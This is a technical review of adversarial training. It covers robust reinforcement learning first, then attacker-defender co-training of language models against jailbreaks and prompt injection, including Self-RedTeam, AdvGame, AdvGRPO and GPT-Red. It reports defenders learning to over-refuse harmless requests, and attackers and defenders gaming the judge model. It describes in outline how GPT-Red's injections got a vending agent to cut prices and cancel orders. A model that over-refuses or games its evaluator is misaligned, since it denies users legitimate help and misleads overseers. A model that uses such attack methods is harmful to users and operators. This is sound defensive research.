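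The comparison is otherwise careful because all the game-based objectives used policy-space response oracles, which should have reduced the effect of differences in how well training reached an equilibrium. But the method needs a lot of compute because it trains a separate policy for every new force distribution to test whether that distribution is feasible. The adversary generates three new distributions at random each round, not with a trained network, and the program calculates how often to use each one. Random proposals may work when the adversary has two numbers to set, but they are unlikely to find a rare weakness when it has thousands.

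### Between minimax and regret

The adversary's objective can also include the best achievable return as a separate term. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, give the adversary the reward

α · (−J) + (1 − α) · V*

where V* is the best return that any protagonist could earn against this adversary. The program estimates V* by training an additional agent, the oracle. With α = 1 the adversary is a minimax adversary, and with α = 0.5 its reward is half the protagonist's regret. With α = 0 it ignores the protagonist and looks for the easiest conditions.

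Small changes in α can make a large difference. Against a robot that walks carefully, the adversary's best response in the table of pushes is no push when α is 0.5 and the heavy push when α is above about 0.56. Huang and colleagues saw a similar effect in a simulated lunar lander whose adversary could delay each command by up to ten steps. Values of 0.4 and 0.5 produced robust landers, 0.6 and 1 produced overly conservative ones, and 0 gave no robustness. They also tried setting α automatically at each update to improve both terms of the adversary's reward, which worked about as well as the best fixed values.

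The protagonist's reward is still its ordinary return, so the game is no longer zero-sum. Huang and colleagues treat it as a Stackelberg game with the protagonist as leader, because a designer chooses a policy first and conditions in the world then test it. If r(θ) is the adversary's best response to protagonist parameters θ, the protagonist follows

dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (dr/dθ) · ∂J/∂ψ

where ψ stands for the adversary's parameters. The first term is the usual gradient, and the second accounts for how the adversary will react. In a zero-sum game the second term vanishes when the adversary is at a smooth best response, since no small change in ψ can then alter J. It matters here because the adversary is also maximizing V*. Calculating it requires second derivatives, whose number grows with the square of the number of parameters.

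In a driving simulation, the protagonist had to merge onto a highway while the adversary controlled how aggressively another car accelerated. Within about 20 iterations, a minimax adversary learned to block the lane before the protagonist could enter it. From then on, the protagonist's reward stayed at its minimum, and its car drove into the end of the ramp. With α = 0.5, the protagonist learned to enter the middle lane and immediately continue to the far lane, out of the other car's way. It also did better than the alternatives when the researchers varied the other car's aggressiveness.

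The improvement came from the update method as well as the objective. When Huang and colleagues kept α at 0.5 but used ordinary gradient updates, training was less stable and its results varied more. They ran their experiments with five random seeds. The networks were small, so it is unclear whether the second-derivative calculation would be practical for a large model.

### When regret is a poor guide

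PAIRED's designer is rewarded with the gap between two learning agents' scores, which may differ greatly from true regret. Suppose the protagonist and the second agent have both learned only to walk fast. Under a light push each scores 2, so the estimated regret is zero, although careful walking would have scored 6. The designer then has no reason to use light pushes, and neither agent learns to cope with them. The estimate misses any weakness that both agents share, and they may well share many, since they learn from the same environments. Similarly, if training fails to find a good policy for a difficult but solvable task, Lanier's method can rule the task out and Huang's can undervalue it.

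A learned designer also adds a third network to training that is already unstable with two, and the designer's reward changes whenever either agent improves. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, a 2023 paper by Mediratta and colleagues, examined why PAIRED had fallen behind methods with no trained designer. Those methods generate environments at random or by making small edits to earlier ones, and keep those with high estimated regret. With several changes to its training procedure, PAIRED matched or exceeded them on mazes and a car-racing task, so the regret objective was not the main obstacle, at least on those tasks.

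Methods without a trained designer still depend on an estimate of regret. Rutherford and colleagues reported in 2024 that the scores these methods used in place of regret tracked the protagonist's success rate, so much of the training went to environments it had already mastered. They proposed choosing environments by p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. This score is highest when the protagonist succeeds half the time and zero when it always or never succeeds. It needs no second agent, but like the rule for test cases in simulated evolution, it can't distinguish a skill that the protagonist is still learning from an outcome that depends on luck.

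Training against an adversary that maximises regret can stall even when regret is calculated exactly. Suppose a robot must choose between two identical doors, one of which hides a reward of 10. The best policy for a given arrangement earns 10, but a robot that cannot see behind the doors averages at most 5 when the adversary places the reward, so its regret is at least 5 however long it trains. If the robot also has a regret of 4 on slippery floors, which practice could reduce to zero, the adversary will still keep presenting the doors. The robot has already minimised its largest regret, so learning to walk on slippery floors would not improve its performance on the training objective.

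Beukman and colleagues identified this problem in 2024 and proposed a stricter objective. Once regret in the worst environments is as low as possible, training preserves the protagonist's behaviour there and then reduces regret in the others. In the example, the robot would keep choosing a door at random while the adversary moved on to slippery floors.

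## What happens when attacker and defender are language models?

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, and users then find wordings, called jailbreaks, that get around the training. Co-training makes the search for jailbreaks part of the training run. One language model, the attacker, rewrites requests to make another, the defender, respond badly, and both learn from the result. The adversary's budget here is a rule about what the attacker may write. No simulator can measure how bad a response is, so a third model usually has to judge it.

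### One round of the game

Each round starts with a seed, a plain request from a dataset, labeled harmful or harmless. The attacker rewrites a harmful seed to make the defender comply, or a harmless one to make it refuse. The defender sees only the rewritten request and replies to it. The judge, whose parameters normally stay fixed, scores the exchange, and the training program uses the scores to update the attacker and the defender.

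Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, introduced a version of this game called Self-RedTeam. The defender gains a reward if its reply is safe and loses the same amount if the reply is harmful. It gains a further reward for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses it for doing the opposite. If each reward is worth 1 point, the totals are:

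| | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 2 | 0 |
| Answer in full | −2 | 2 |

This part of the reward is zero-sum. Without harmless requests, a defender that refused every message would earn the maximum of 2. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, that defender averages 1, while a defender that can tell them apart averages 2.

Over-refusal can still be the best response when the defender is unsure. If a request has a probability p of being harmful, refusing earns 2p on average and answering earns

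−2p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 4p

so the defender should refuse whenever p is above one third. If a perfect attacker made the two kinds of request indistinguishable, p would be one half for all of them, and the defender should refuse everything. Such a defender is the language-model version of a conservative policy. The designer can move the threshold by changing the weights, but any threshold gives up either some safety or some helpfulness.

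The attacker also has to keep the seed's meaning. If it turned a harmless seed into a dangerous request and the judge used the seed's label, the attacker would win when the defender rightly refused, and training would push the defender to comply. Self-RedTeam's judge labels the rewritten request instead, but the attacker could still upset the balance between harmful and harmless requests. Liu and colleagues therefore reward it for rewordings that keep the seed's label. This rule serves the same purpose as a pixel limit for images, except that another fallible model has to enforce it. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker alone against a frozen defender, its rewordings became markedly less faithful to the seeds.

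### One model in both roles

Self-RedTeam uses self-play, with a single network acting as both attacker and defender under different instructions. Before each public message, the player writes reasoning that its opponent cannot see. The defender receives half of the seed prompts unaltered, so that it also practises on plain requests. The two roles push the same parameters in opposite directions, and Liu and colleagues found it critical to normalise the advantages separately for each role.

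They also prove that the defender gives only safe replies at equilibrium if the judge scores an unsafe reply −1, a refusal 0 and any other safe reply between 0 and 1. If the defender gave an unsafe reply to even one prompt, the attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender's average to −1. The defender could then do better by refusing everything, so this would not be an equilibrium.

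This is the minimax bound with e equal to zero, and it has the same limits. One is that training may never reach an equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Here, a reply also counts as safe whenever the judge rates it safe, and a defender that refuses everything would satisfy the guarantee.

They compared self-play with training on a fixed set of attacks, using Qwen2.5-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters. Some runs also included ordinary conversations to preserve the model's general quality. The table gives the attack success rate, which is the share of jailbreak prompts that made the defender fail, on three sets of test prompts: HarmBench, WildJailbreak and DAN ("Do Anything Now"). The last column shows how often an automatic judge preferred the model's answers over a reference model's on ordinary questions.

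| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 74.2% | 21.7% | 36.9% |
| Fixed attacks | 8.3% | 51.4% | 12.2% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 4.6% | 27.2% | 4.0% | 21.0% |
| Fixed attacks, conversations | 8.4% | 50.5% | 10.4% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, conversations | 6.4% | 37.2% | 10.6% | 38.1% |

Self-play made the model clearly safer than training on fixed attacks did, but also worse at conversation. Adding ordinary conversations to the training restored its conversational ability but lost part of the safety gain and all of the advantage on DAN. The fixed-attack runs also had no attacker rewriting the requests, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of rewriting from the effect of the attacker's learning.

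### Two models with different goals

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue against sharing one network between attacker and defender, because a model that can write harmful attacks when instructed to is necessarily unsafe as a defender. Their method, AdvGame, trains two separate models. The Llama model they used refused to write attacks, so for those experiments they started the attacker from a copy with its refusal behaviour removed.

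They also object to the zero-sum reward. AdvGame's defender should respond to a harmful request with a "deflection", which engages with the topic and offers safe, related information. A zero-sum attacker wins whenever the deflection is poor, and gibberish is a very poor deflection. The attacker could therefore succeed by confusing the defender, without ever finding a way to extract dangerous help. To prevent this, Paulus and colleagues reward the attacker for compliance when the seed is harmful and for deflection when it is harmless. With invented scores out of 10, the possible replies to a harmful seed compare as follows:

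| Reply | Defender's score | Zero-sum attacker | AdvGame attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good deflection | 9 | −9 | 0 |
| Full compliance | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A zero-sum attacker gains as much from making the defender produce gibberish as from making it comply, while AdvGame's attacker gains nothing from gibberish. The argument applies less strongly to Self-RedTeam's own rewards. If its classifiers label gibberish as neither harmful nor a refusal, an attacker that provokes it with a harmful seed gets 0, between the −2 for a refusal and the 2 for a harmful answer. Paulus and colleagues' ablations, experiments that change one part of the method at a time, do not include a zero-sum version of AdvGame, so they do not show how much abandoning zero-sum rewards matters.

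AdvGame's judge compares two replies and picks the better one. For each seed, the attacker writes two rewordings, and the defender writes two replies to each. The defender learns from the judge's choice between replies to the same rewording. The attacker learns from a comparison between its two rewordings, using the defender's better reply to each, so it trains against a slightly improved defender. A rewording that changes the seed's meaning automatically loses to one that does not.

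The update uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which lowers the loss

−log σ( β · log [ π(w)·π₀(l) / (π₀(w)·π(l)) ] )

Here w is the winning text, l is the losing text, π is the model in training, π₀ is the original model and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The loss falls as the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's grows relative to the same ratio under the original model. The constant β, which is 0.1 in these experiments, controls how close the model stays to the original. Because a comparison can rank two failed attacks, the attacker can keep learning even when a pass-or-fail reward would give it no signal.

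Keeping the attacker close to the original model also keeps its attacks readable, which limits the range of attacks it can try. Paulus and colleagues tested their Qwen2.5-7B defender against PAIR, a program that writes readable attacks, and GCG, which searches for effective strings of characters whether or not they are readable. PAIR's success rate on HarmBench fell from 45.0 per cent against the original model to 7.2 per cent against the defender, while GCG's fell from 61.6 to 25.3 per cent. GCG succeeded slightly less often against Self-RedTeam's defender, at 23.4 per cent.

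Paulus and colleagues show that their game has a unique equilibrium if each player can choose its response to every input separately. But their equilibrium defender can base its reply on the original seed, which the real defender never sees. The real defender has to guess the seed's label from the wording, as in the calculation of p above, and the best guess depends on how often the attacker disguises each kind of request.

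### Training the attacker first

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses two models, an attacker and a defender. Its method, AdvGRPO, uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which learns from groups of attempts, as in the earlier pass-or-fail example. The attacker first trains alone against GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. It then trains with a fresh defender, and the two take turns of 10 updates each. *MAGIC* (2026) also starts by teaching the attacker to write attacks, then trains each side against a frozen opponent.

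The head start matters because language models are poor attackers without it. Before training, Qwen2.5-14B got harmful replies from GPT-4.1 for 33.0 per cent of HarmBench's requests with a single message, and training raised this to 79.5 per cent. Removing a model's refusals is not enough to make it a good attacker, since a Llama model with its refusals removed succeeded only 14.0 per cent of the time.

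AdvGRPO's judge gives graded scores. It rates the defender's reply from 0 to 10 for relevance a, harmful content c and detail d, and the attack score is

A = a · (c + d) / 200

An irrelevant reply scores 0 however harmful or detailed it is, and a reply with 8 for relevance and 5 for both harm and detail scores 0.4. The attacker also receives a score for the quality of its own prompt, including how faithful it is to the original request, so it can still learn when every attack fails. One attacker that reasoned before writing began with a success rate of 0.5 per cent on HarmBench, partly because it identified the task as adversarial and censored its own output. With an additional score for its reasoning, it reached 71.0 per cent.

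When several scores are added together, one that varies little can have little effect on training. Suppose the attack score ranges from 0 to 1 within a group while the prompt score ranges only from 0.50 to 0.54. If the program added them directly, prompt quality would hardly affect which attempts it reinforced. AdvGRPO therefore rescales each score to the same spread within the group, then applies the designer's weights and adds the results.

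Its harmless requests go to the defender without rewriting. The defender earns reward for relevant, detailed answers to them, so it cannot succeed by refusing everything. Unlike the attackers in Self-RedTeam and AdvGame, the attacker never tries to make a harmless request look dangerous.

### Does a stronger attacker produce a safer defender?

The cleanest test of whether the attacker needs to learn comes from AdvGame. Paulus and colleagues repeated their training with an attacker that learned to produce the right output format but not to become better at jailbreaking. They also tried changing the judge and removing an averaging step. These are the attack success rates for Qwen2.5-7B:

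| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker does not improve | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge sees one reply at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No parameter averaging | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

Training the attacker improved the results on all three benchmarks, but most of the reduction in attack success occurred without it. Training the defender against a fixed attacker that rewrites each request achieved about 99 per cent of the full reduction on HarmBench, 87 per cent on WildJailbreak and 82 per cent on DAN. The judge and the averaging made a larger difference than training the attacker.

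Bullwinkel and colleagues varied the size of the attacker but kept the same Qwen2.5-7B defender. After the defender was trained against a 7-billion-parameter attacker, the success rate of attacks on it was 8.1 per cent on HarmBench, 31.7 on WildJailbreak and 25.7 on DAN. With a 14-billion-parameter attacker, the rates were 4.7, 21.2 and 24.0 per cent. They conclude that a more capable attacker leads to a more robust defender.

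Each of those results comes from a single run. In a separate experiment, they repeated their full method with three random seeds, and the standard deviations were 1.2 points on HarmBench, 5.4 on WildJailbreak and 5.8 on DAN. If both attackers' results vary this much, two runs of the same method would typically differ by about 1.7, 7.6 and 8.2 points. The observed 3.4-point gap on HarmBench is therefore fairly good evidence of a real effect. The 10.5-point gap on WildJailbreak is weaker evidence, and the 1.7-point gap on DAN could easily be chance.

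The head start has similar support. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the defender dominated without it, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering new strategies. Most attacks then fail alike, so the groups give little training signal. Over three seeds without the head start, attack success averaged 7.1 per cent on HarmBench, compared with 4.9 for the full method, and 32.1 per cent on WildJailbreak, compared with 21.8. The standard deviation on WildJailbreak across those seeds was 16.9 points, so the difference between the averages is about as large as its uncertainty. The defender's early advantage slowed or weakened learning but did not stop it, since even these defenders ended up far safer than the original model, which had attack success rates of 18.8 per cent on HarmBench and 85.9 per cent on WildJailbreak.

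### When the defender refuses too much

The larger attacker in AdvGRPO also made the defender more cautious. WildJailbreak includes harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks. The defender answered 99.2 per cent of them before training, 95.6 per cent after training against the smaller attacker and 88.8 per cent after training against the larger one. XSTest includes harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process. The defender answered 95.6 per cent of these after training against the smaller attacker and 93.6 per cent after training against the larger one.

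AdvGRPO's training data may explain part of this. Every disguised request the defender sees in training is harmful, because the harmless requests are in plain language. A defender would therefore do well in training by refusing anything that looks disguised, and a better attacker strengthens the incentive to learn this shortcut. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the drop comes from single runs.

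Paulus and colleagues found that AdvGame reduced their Llama defender's answer rate on harmless WildJailbreak requests from 98.8 to 69.9 per cent, while the Qwen defender's rate fell only from 100.0 to 94.4 per cent. They suggest that the Llama attacker was less able to write harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks, so its defender had too little practice with them. The same Llama defender improved from 84.4 to 88.0 per cent on XSTest, so it had evidently become suspicious of the structure of requests rather than their vocabulary.

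The two explanations are compatible if the defender's tendency to refuse depends on the attacker's relative skill with harmful and harmless seeds. An attacker that is good at disguising harmful requests but poor at writing suspicious-looking harmless ones trains the defender to refuse. Paulus and colleagues mention a known remedy, which is to add more harmless requests in the style of jailbreaks, but they left it out of their experiments to isolate the effect of the game.

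Reasoning before answering can also help a model avoid refusing harmless requests. Liu and colleagues found that a Llama model trained with self-play but without private reasoning answered 52.8 per cent of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, while one trained with both answered 93.6 per cent. The difference was much smaller for a Qwen model.

A low attack success rate can therefore be misleading by itself. Paulus and colleagues tested a released model from an earlier method by Wang and others, which trained an attacker and a defender in separate phases. Only 0.1 per cent of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts succeeded, but the model answered only 11.2 per cent of the harmless ones. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of general helpfulness, was 4.4 per cent, compared with 41.0 per cent for AdvGame's Llama defender.

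### Why the published scores are hard to compare

All three groups tested Qwen2.5-7B before any co-training, yet they obtained different scores:

| Measured by | HarmBench attacks | WildJailbreak attacks | DAN attacks | Harmless XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 27.8% | 86.4% | 39.0% | 94.8% |
| Paulus and colleagues | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% | 82.4% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 95.6% |

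At least part of the difference comes from the judges used in testing. Paulus and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether a reply was harmful, rather than whether it was a refusal. Bullwinkel and colleagues used the classifier recommended for each benchmark. AdvGame and the larger-attacker version of AdvGRPO both reached 4.7 per cent on HarmBench, but they started from 31.6 and 18.8 per cent respectively, and their results are on different scales.

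The problem also affects claims about over-refusal. Bullwinkel and colleagues copied the scores for AdvGame and Self-RedTeam from Paulus and colleagues' paper. There, AdvGame scored 81.2 per cent on XSTest, only 1.2 points below the original model's 82.4. Bullwinkel and colleagues' own score for the original model was 95.6 per cent, which makes AdvGame's loss look like more than 14 points. The claim that AdvGRPO preserves helpfulness better on this benchmark rests largely on comparing scores from the two different evaluations.

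Comparisons within a single paper can also be uneven. Paulus and colleagues scored Self-RedTeam with their own judge and found it much less safe than AdvGame. But AdvGame trained on 16 GPUs for up to 48 hours (768 GPU-hours), while Liu and colleagues report training Self-RedTeam on four GPUs of the same type for about 2 to 4 hours (8 to 16 GPU-hours). Some of AdvGame's advantage may come from longer training, and the comparison cannot separate that effect from the effect of changing the game.

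### Learning to please the judge

A judge rewards both players, so either can improve its score by exploiting the judge's mistakes. Bullwinkel and colleagues had to add fixed checks for two such cases. In multi-turn conversations, the attacker often answered the harmful request itself instead of writing a prompt for the defender. One check gives these messages a prompt score of zero if they contain formatting typical of an answer, such as headings or numbered lists. The other gives the defender no reward for replying mostly in a non-Latin script to an English request, which could otherwise be an easy way to evade the judge.

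AdvGame's experiments suggest a subtler form of exploitation of the judge. When Paulus and colleagues let the judge see only one reply at a time, both players received higher rewards during training, but the final defender was less safe and less useful. A smaller judge also gave higher rewards than a larger one. Scores from different judges are not directly comparable, so higher rewards alone would not show exploitation. The worse test results make exploitation more plausible, although a noisier judge could also cause them without being exploited.

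Liu and colleagues give several reasons to think that Self-RedTeam's gains are real. They trained one defender with Qwen3Guard as the judge instead of WildGuard, then tested it with WildGuard. This defender was safer than the untrained model and did slightly better on most measures than the one trained with WildGuard. Separate judges also found fewer failures under adaptive attacks. The defenders generally improved on benchmarks that use predefined labels, although on one of these, StrongREJECT, the trained Llama model refused 95.8 per cent of harmful requests, down from 97.1. The evidence makes it unlikely that the defender merely learned one judge's quirks, but different judges may make the same mistakes.

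*TriPlay-RL* (2026) trains the judge along with the attacker and defender. It reports gains of 20 to 50 per cent in the attacker's effectiveness and 10 to 30 per cent in the defender's safety. Training the judge could correct mistakes that a fixed judge would keep making. But it also changes the scoring during training, so a rise in reward is harder to interpret unless an independent judge confirms the improvement.

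### Averaging and the dispute over GRPO

AdvGame keeps a running average of each model's parameters and uses these averaged copies to write the training prompts and replies. A sudden change in one model therefore reaches its opponent gradually. Paulus and colleagues give a decay rate of 0.95, which normally means that the average keeps 95 per cent of its old value at each step. It would then reflect roughly the last 20 steps. However, their printed formula gives the 95 per cent weight to the current parameters, which would make the average almost identical to the current model.

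Removing the averaging did more damage than any other change in the paper's results table, but averaging does not help every algorithm. In a version of AdvGame that used GRPO, averaging raised the attack success rate from 14.9 to 33.6 per cent on HarmBench and from 31.7 to 63.7 per cent on DAN. Both scores with averaging were worse than the original model's. DPO can learn from text written by another version of the model, whereas GRPO works best with text from the current one.

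Paulus and colleagues found GRPO unstable even without averaging. The reward swung widely, and the resulting Qwen defender was less safe than the one trained with DPO. On Llama, GRPO reduced attack success to below 2 per cent on all three benchmarks, but the defender answered only 45.6 per cent of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. They suggest that better settings or rewards might help.

Bullwinkel and colleagues dispute the finding. In AdvGRPO, the defender's helpfulness stayed high in every run, including runs without the attacker's head start, runs without separate rescaling of the scores, and runs with turns of one update instead of ten. So none of these features alone can explain the difference between the two groups' results. The groups also used different judges, and AdvGRPO trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, which may limit how much the model changes.

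However, helpfulness can stay steady during training while the final result varies from one seed to the next. When Bullwinkel and colleagues removed the separate rescaling, attack success on WildJailbreak averaged 30.4 per cent over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 14.9 points. Whether GRPO counts as stable depends on whether a designer cares about steady helpfulness during training or similar results across seeds.

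### Attackers that keep using the same strategy

An attacker may keep using a single strategy that wins, a form of mode collapse, and so teach the defender to resist little else. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort attacks into 35 tactics. When the attacker trained against a frozen defender, 86.3 per cent of its attacks used the same tactic. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30 per cent, presumably because the defender learned to resist whichever tactic became common.

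Co-training does not reliably prevent collapse. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that their attackers settled on a narrow range of cover stories, and suspect this is why the defender remained weak on DAN. They stopped co-training once the attack score levelled off, because further training might only fit the defender more closely to those few strategies.

They tried two ways to restore variety in attackers trained against a fixed GPT-4.1. The first rewarded randomness in the attacker's choice of words. A moderate reward made the wording more varied but lowered attack success from 83.9 to 73.4 per cent, and a slightly larger one produced incoherent text. The second balanced the updates that raise and lower randomness, and left attack success and variety almost unchanged. In every case, the attackers still relied on a narrow set of strategies. An attacker can express the same idea in thousands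 of ways, so random wording need not lead to new strategies.

Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, therefore reward variety in strategy directly. They divide attacks into 120 cells, one for each combination of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles, and measure how evenly the attacker uses them:

evenness = H(p) / log 120

H(p) is the entropy of the attacker's distribution over the cells. An attacker that uses all 120 cells equally scores 1, and one that uses only four equally scores about 0.29. Each new attack earns a bonus for how much it increases the entropy of the collection so far, as a share of the largest increase possible at that point. Without that scaling, the bonus would shrink towards zero as the collection grew.

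The attacker labels its own strategy in its output, and the program uses that label to assign the attack to a cell. The attacker could therefore collect the bonus by relabelling an old attack. To limit this, Yu and colleagues rely on initial training with labelled examples, a reward for following the required format, and a later audit.

Their method also counters forgetting by replaying old attacks. The program stores successful attacks and keeps a count of later successes s and failures f for each. Its estimate of an attack's success rate is

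(1 + s) / (2 + s + f)

A new entry starts with one success, which gives it an estimated success rate of two thirds. One refusal lowers this to one half, and a second lowers it to 0.4, at which point the program can discard the attack. The counts also fade over time, because an old refusal is weak evidence about a defender that has since changed. To choose attacks for replay, the program draws a plausible success rate for each from the range that its counts allow, so it favours attacks that have worked but sometimes retests uncertain ones. Yu and colleagues report that the attacks covered a broader range and that the defender resisted unfamiliar attacks better, without losing general ability.

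### Models that use tools

A language model that browses the web or reads email faces another kind of attack, called prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in a web page, message or tool result, and the model may follow them as though they came from its user. The attacker's budget then covers text from these sources, and failure can mean taking a harmful action instead of writing a harmful reply. A defender that has learned to recognise disguised requests from users may not have learned to ignore instructions in a document.

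Less co-training work has been done on prompt injection. Paulus and colleagues say that hand-written, static attacks still dominate prompt-injection research, although some groups have trained attackers against frozen defenders. Liu and colleagues cite *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang and others, 2025), which trains against prompt injections with a population of models. Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and AdvGRPO were all tested on conversations, so their results provide little evidence about whether a defender with access to tools would act safely.

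## Has it worked on deployed language models?

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained an attacker of the same name and then used it to help train the GPT-5.6 family of models, which the public uses. The attacker specialises in prompt injection. It makes both indirect injections, which hide instructions in material that the model reads, and direct ones, in which the user types instructions to try to override rules set by the company that runs the application.

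### What GPT-Red may change

The training program takes an ordinary task, such as searching the web or repairing code, and interrupts it at one point. GPT-Red may then alter either a single tool result, such as a search result or the body of an email, or a small set of ordinary files. It may not alter privileged files, such as the one that holds the user's standing instructions. It sees the user's latest message and the original text at the point of attack, and it receives a goal, such as making the defender send simulated private data to an outside address or delete a directory.

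GPT-Red can test drafts before it submits a final attack. A tool inserts each draft into the task and runs the defender from that point. GPT-Red sometimes sees everything the defender then did, and often the probabilities the defender gave to its words. GPT-Red can also write programs that test many variants at once. Wallace and colleagues evaluated this tool with a frozen attacker. For the same number of queries to the defender, revising an attack step by step succeeded more often than writing independent attacks, especially when the attacker had many queries.

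Code and other language models check that each final attack follows the rules. They can reject text that is too long or does not fit the format of the tool result, and an invalid attack receives no reward. Without these checks, GPT-Red could succeed by changing something that no real outsider controls, such as how the search tool works.

The rewards for an indirect injection depend on two outcomes, whether the attack achieved its goal and whether the defender finished the user's task. Simplified to 0 and 1, they are:

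| What the defender does | Attacker's reward | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the injection and finishes the task | 0 | 1 |
| Follows the injection | 1 | 0 |
| Ignores the injection but abandons the task | 0 | 0 |

Both players get nothing in the last case, so the game is not zero-sum. A defender therefore can't do well by refusing to read web pages, and an attacker gains nothing by merely confusing the defender. AdvGame drops zero-sum rewards for a similar reason.

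For direct injections, the rewards are often symmetrical. A program checks whether the defender broke a rule, for example by revealing a secret number. The attackers commonly exploited ambiguous rules by sending requests for which the program would mark even a reasonable answer as a violation. OpenAI later revised the grading to make such exploits harder.

### Experiments with frozen and trained attackers

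Wallace and colleagues train separate attacker and defender models in the same run, a method they call self-play. They first studied it in controlled experiments on direct injections. The attacker started as an internal model trained only to be helpful, and the defender started as one of the smaller GPT-5 models.

Wallace and colleagues compared defenders trained against three attackers: a frozen one, a frozen one that could test its drafts, and one that learned. The defender trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and was the most robust to attacks held out from training. Training the attacker also helped in AdvGame's comparison. Wallace and colleagues present their result as a plot of average robustness, so the size of the benefit is harder to judge than in AdvGame, where training against a frozen attacker already achieved most of the improvement.

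During training, the attack success rate repeatedly fell as the defender learned to resist one strategy, then recovered as the attacker found another. The researchers tested saved versions of the attacker against saved versions of the defender to check whether the attacker was cycling back to strategies it had abandoned. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones against every version of the defender, so they had not lost the ability to beat old opponents.

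An attacker trained against a fixed target did well against that target but worse against others, and was more likely to suffer mode collapse. Co-training with a single defender often ended in mode collapse too, so the researchers gave the attacker many defenders with different strengths. In one run it faced nine frozen models, and attacks that worked on one did not always work on the other eight. The attacker had evidently learned to look for each defender's particular weaknesses. Vinitsky and colleagues found a similar benefit for simulated robots, but in their work the protagonist faced a population of adversaries.

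### From past defenders to GPT-5.6

For the production run, OpenAI started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it against past models up to and including GPT-5.5. The run used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent commercial models. According to the company's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), GPT-5.6's training used injections that GPT-Red generated after its own training was complete. GPT-Red's training therefore could not draw on GPT-5.6's responses. At this stage GPT-Red was closer to a fixed attack than to a co-trained adversary, and attacker and defender took turns across model generations instead of within a run.

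OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases so that outsiders do not get access to its attacking ability. The separation also avoids Paulus and colleagues' objection to Self-RedTeam, whose single network has to be both a good attacker and a safe defender.

GPT-Red was a strong attacker by the time it attacked GPT-5.6. OpenAI tested it on scenarios from a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of the scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for the human contestants. Some of that advantage came from testing draft attacks on the defender. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the humans with a single attempt and did much better when it could query the defender.

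GPT-Red also attacked a language model that ran a working vending-machine business in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

### How GPT-5.6 performed

Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 on several kinds of injection:

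| Test | Source of the attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Competition scenarios, rerun | GPT-Red, with test queries | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Held-out attacks, datasets and domains | GPT-Red | GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89% |
| Competition attacks from 2025 | People | No genuine successes |
| One hard class of direct injection | A specialised trained attacker | GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% |

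To choose the held-out attacks, the researchers ran each of GPT-Red's attacks several times against a defender and ranked the attacks by average success. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. If four attacks succeeded 10, 20, 60 and 90 per cent of the time, GPT-5.6 would train on the first two and be tested on the other two. A random split would put equally strong attacks in both halves, so this split is a harder test of whether the model learned something general. However, both halves come from the same attacker and may share patterns that GPT-5.6 learned to recognise.

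The researchers also held out one dataset from each area, such as web search, and the whole area of agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs programs. The settings were new to GPT-5.6, but GPT-Red still wrote the attacks. At the lower end of the range, GPT-5.6 failed against almost half of them. But its scores rose during training even though it never trained on these attacks, so at least some of what it learned carried over to the new settings.

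The difference from GPT-5.1 on the hard class is large, but it is weaker evidence of GPT-Red's effect because the two models are several generations apart and differ in much more than their training against injections. The direct test would compare GPT-5.6 with a version trained without GPT-Red's attacks, but Wallace and colleagues do not report one.

Older scores show how hard it is to tell what caused an improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to a fixed set of attacks through connected services such as email rose from 64.9 per cent for GPT-5.1 to 97.1 per cent for GPT-5.2. Wallace and colleagues say that OpenAI used attacks from GPT-Red's precursors as early as GPT-5.2, but the announcement says their use began with GPT-5.3. If the announcement is right, something other than those attacks caused the increase.

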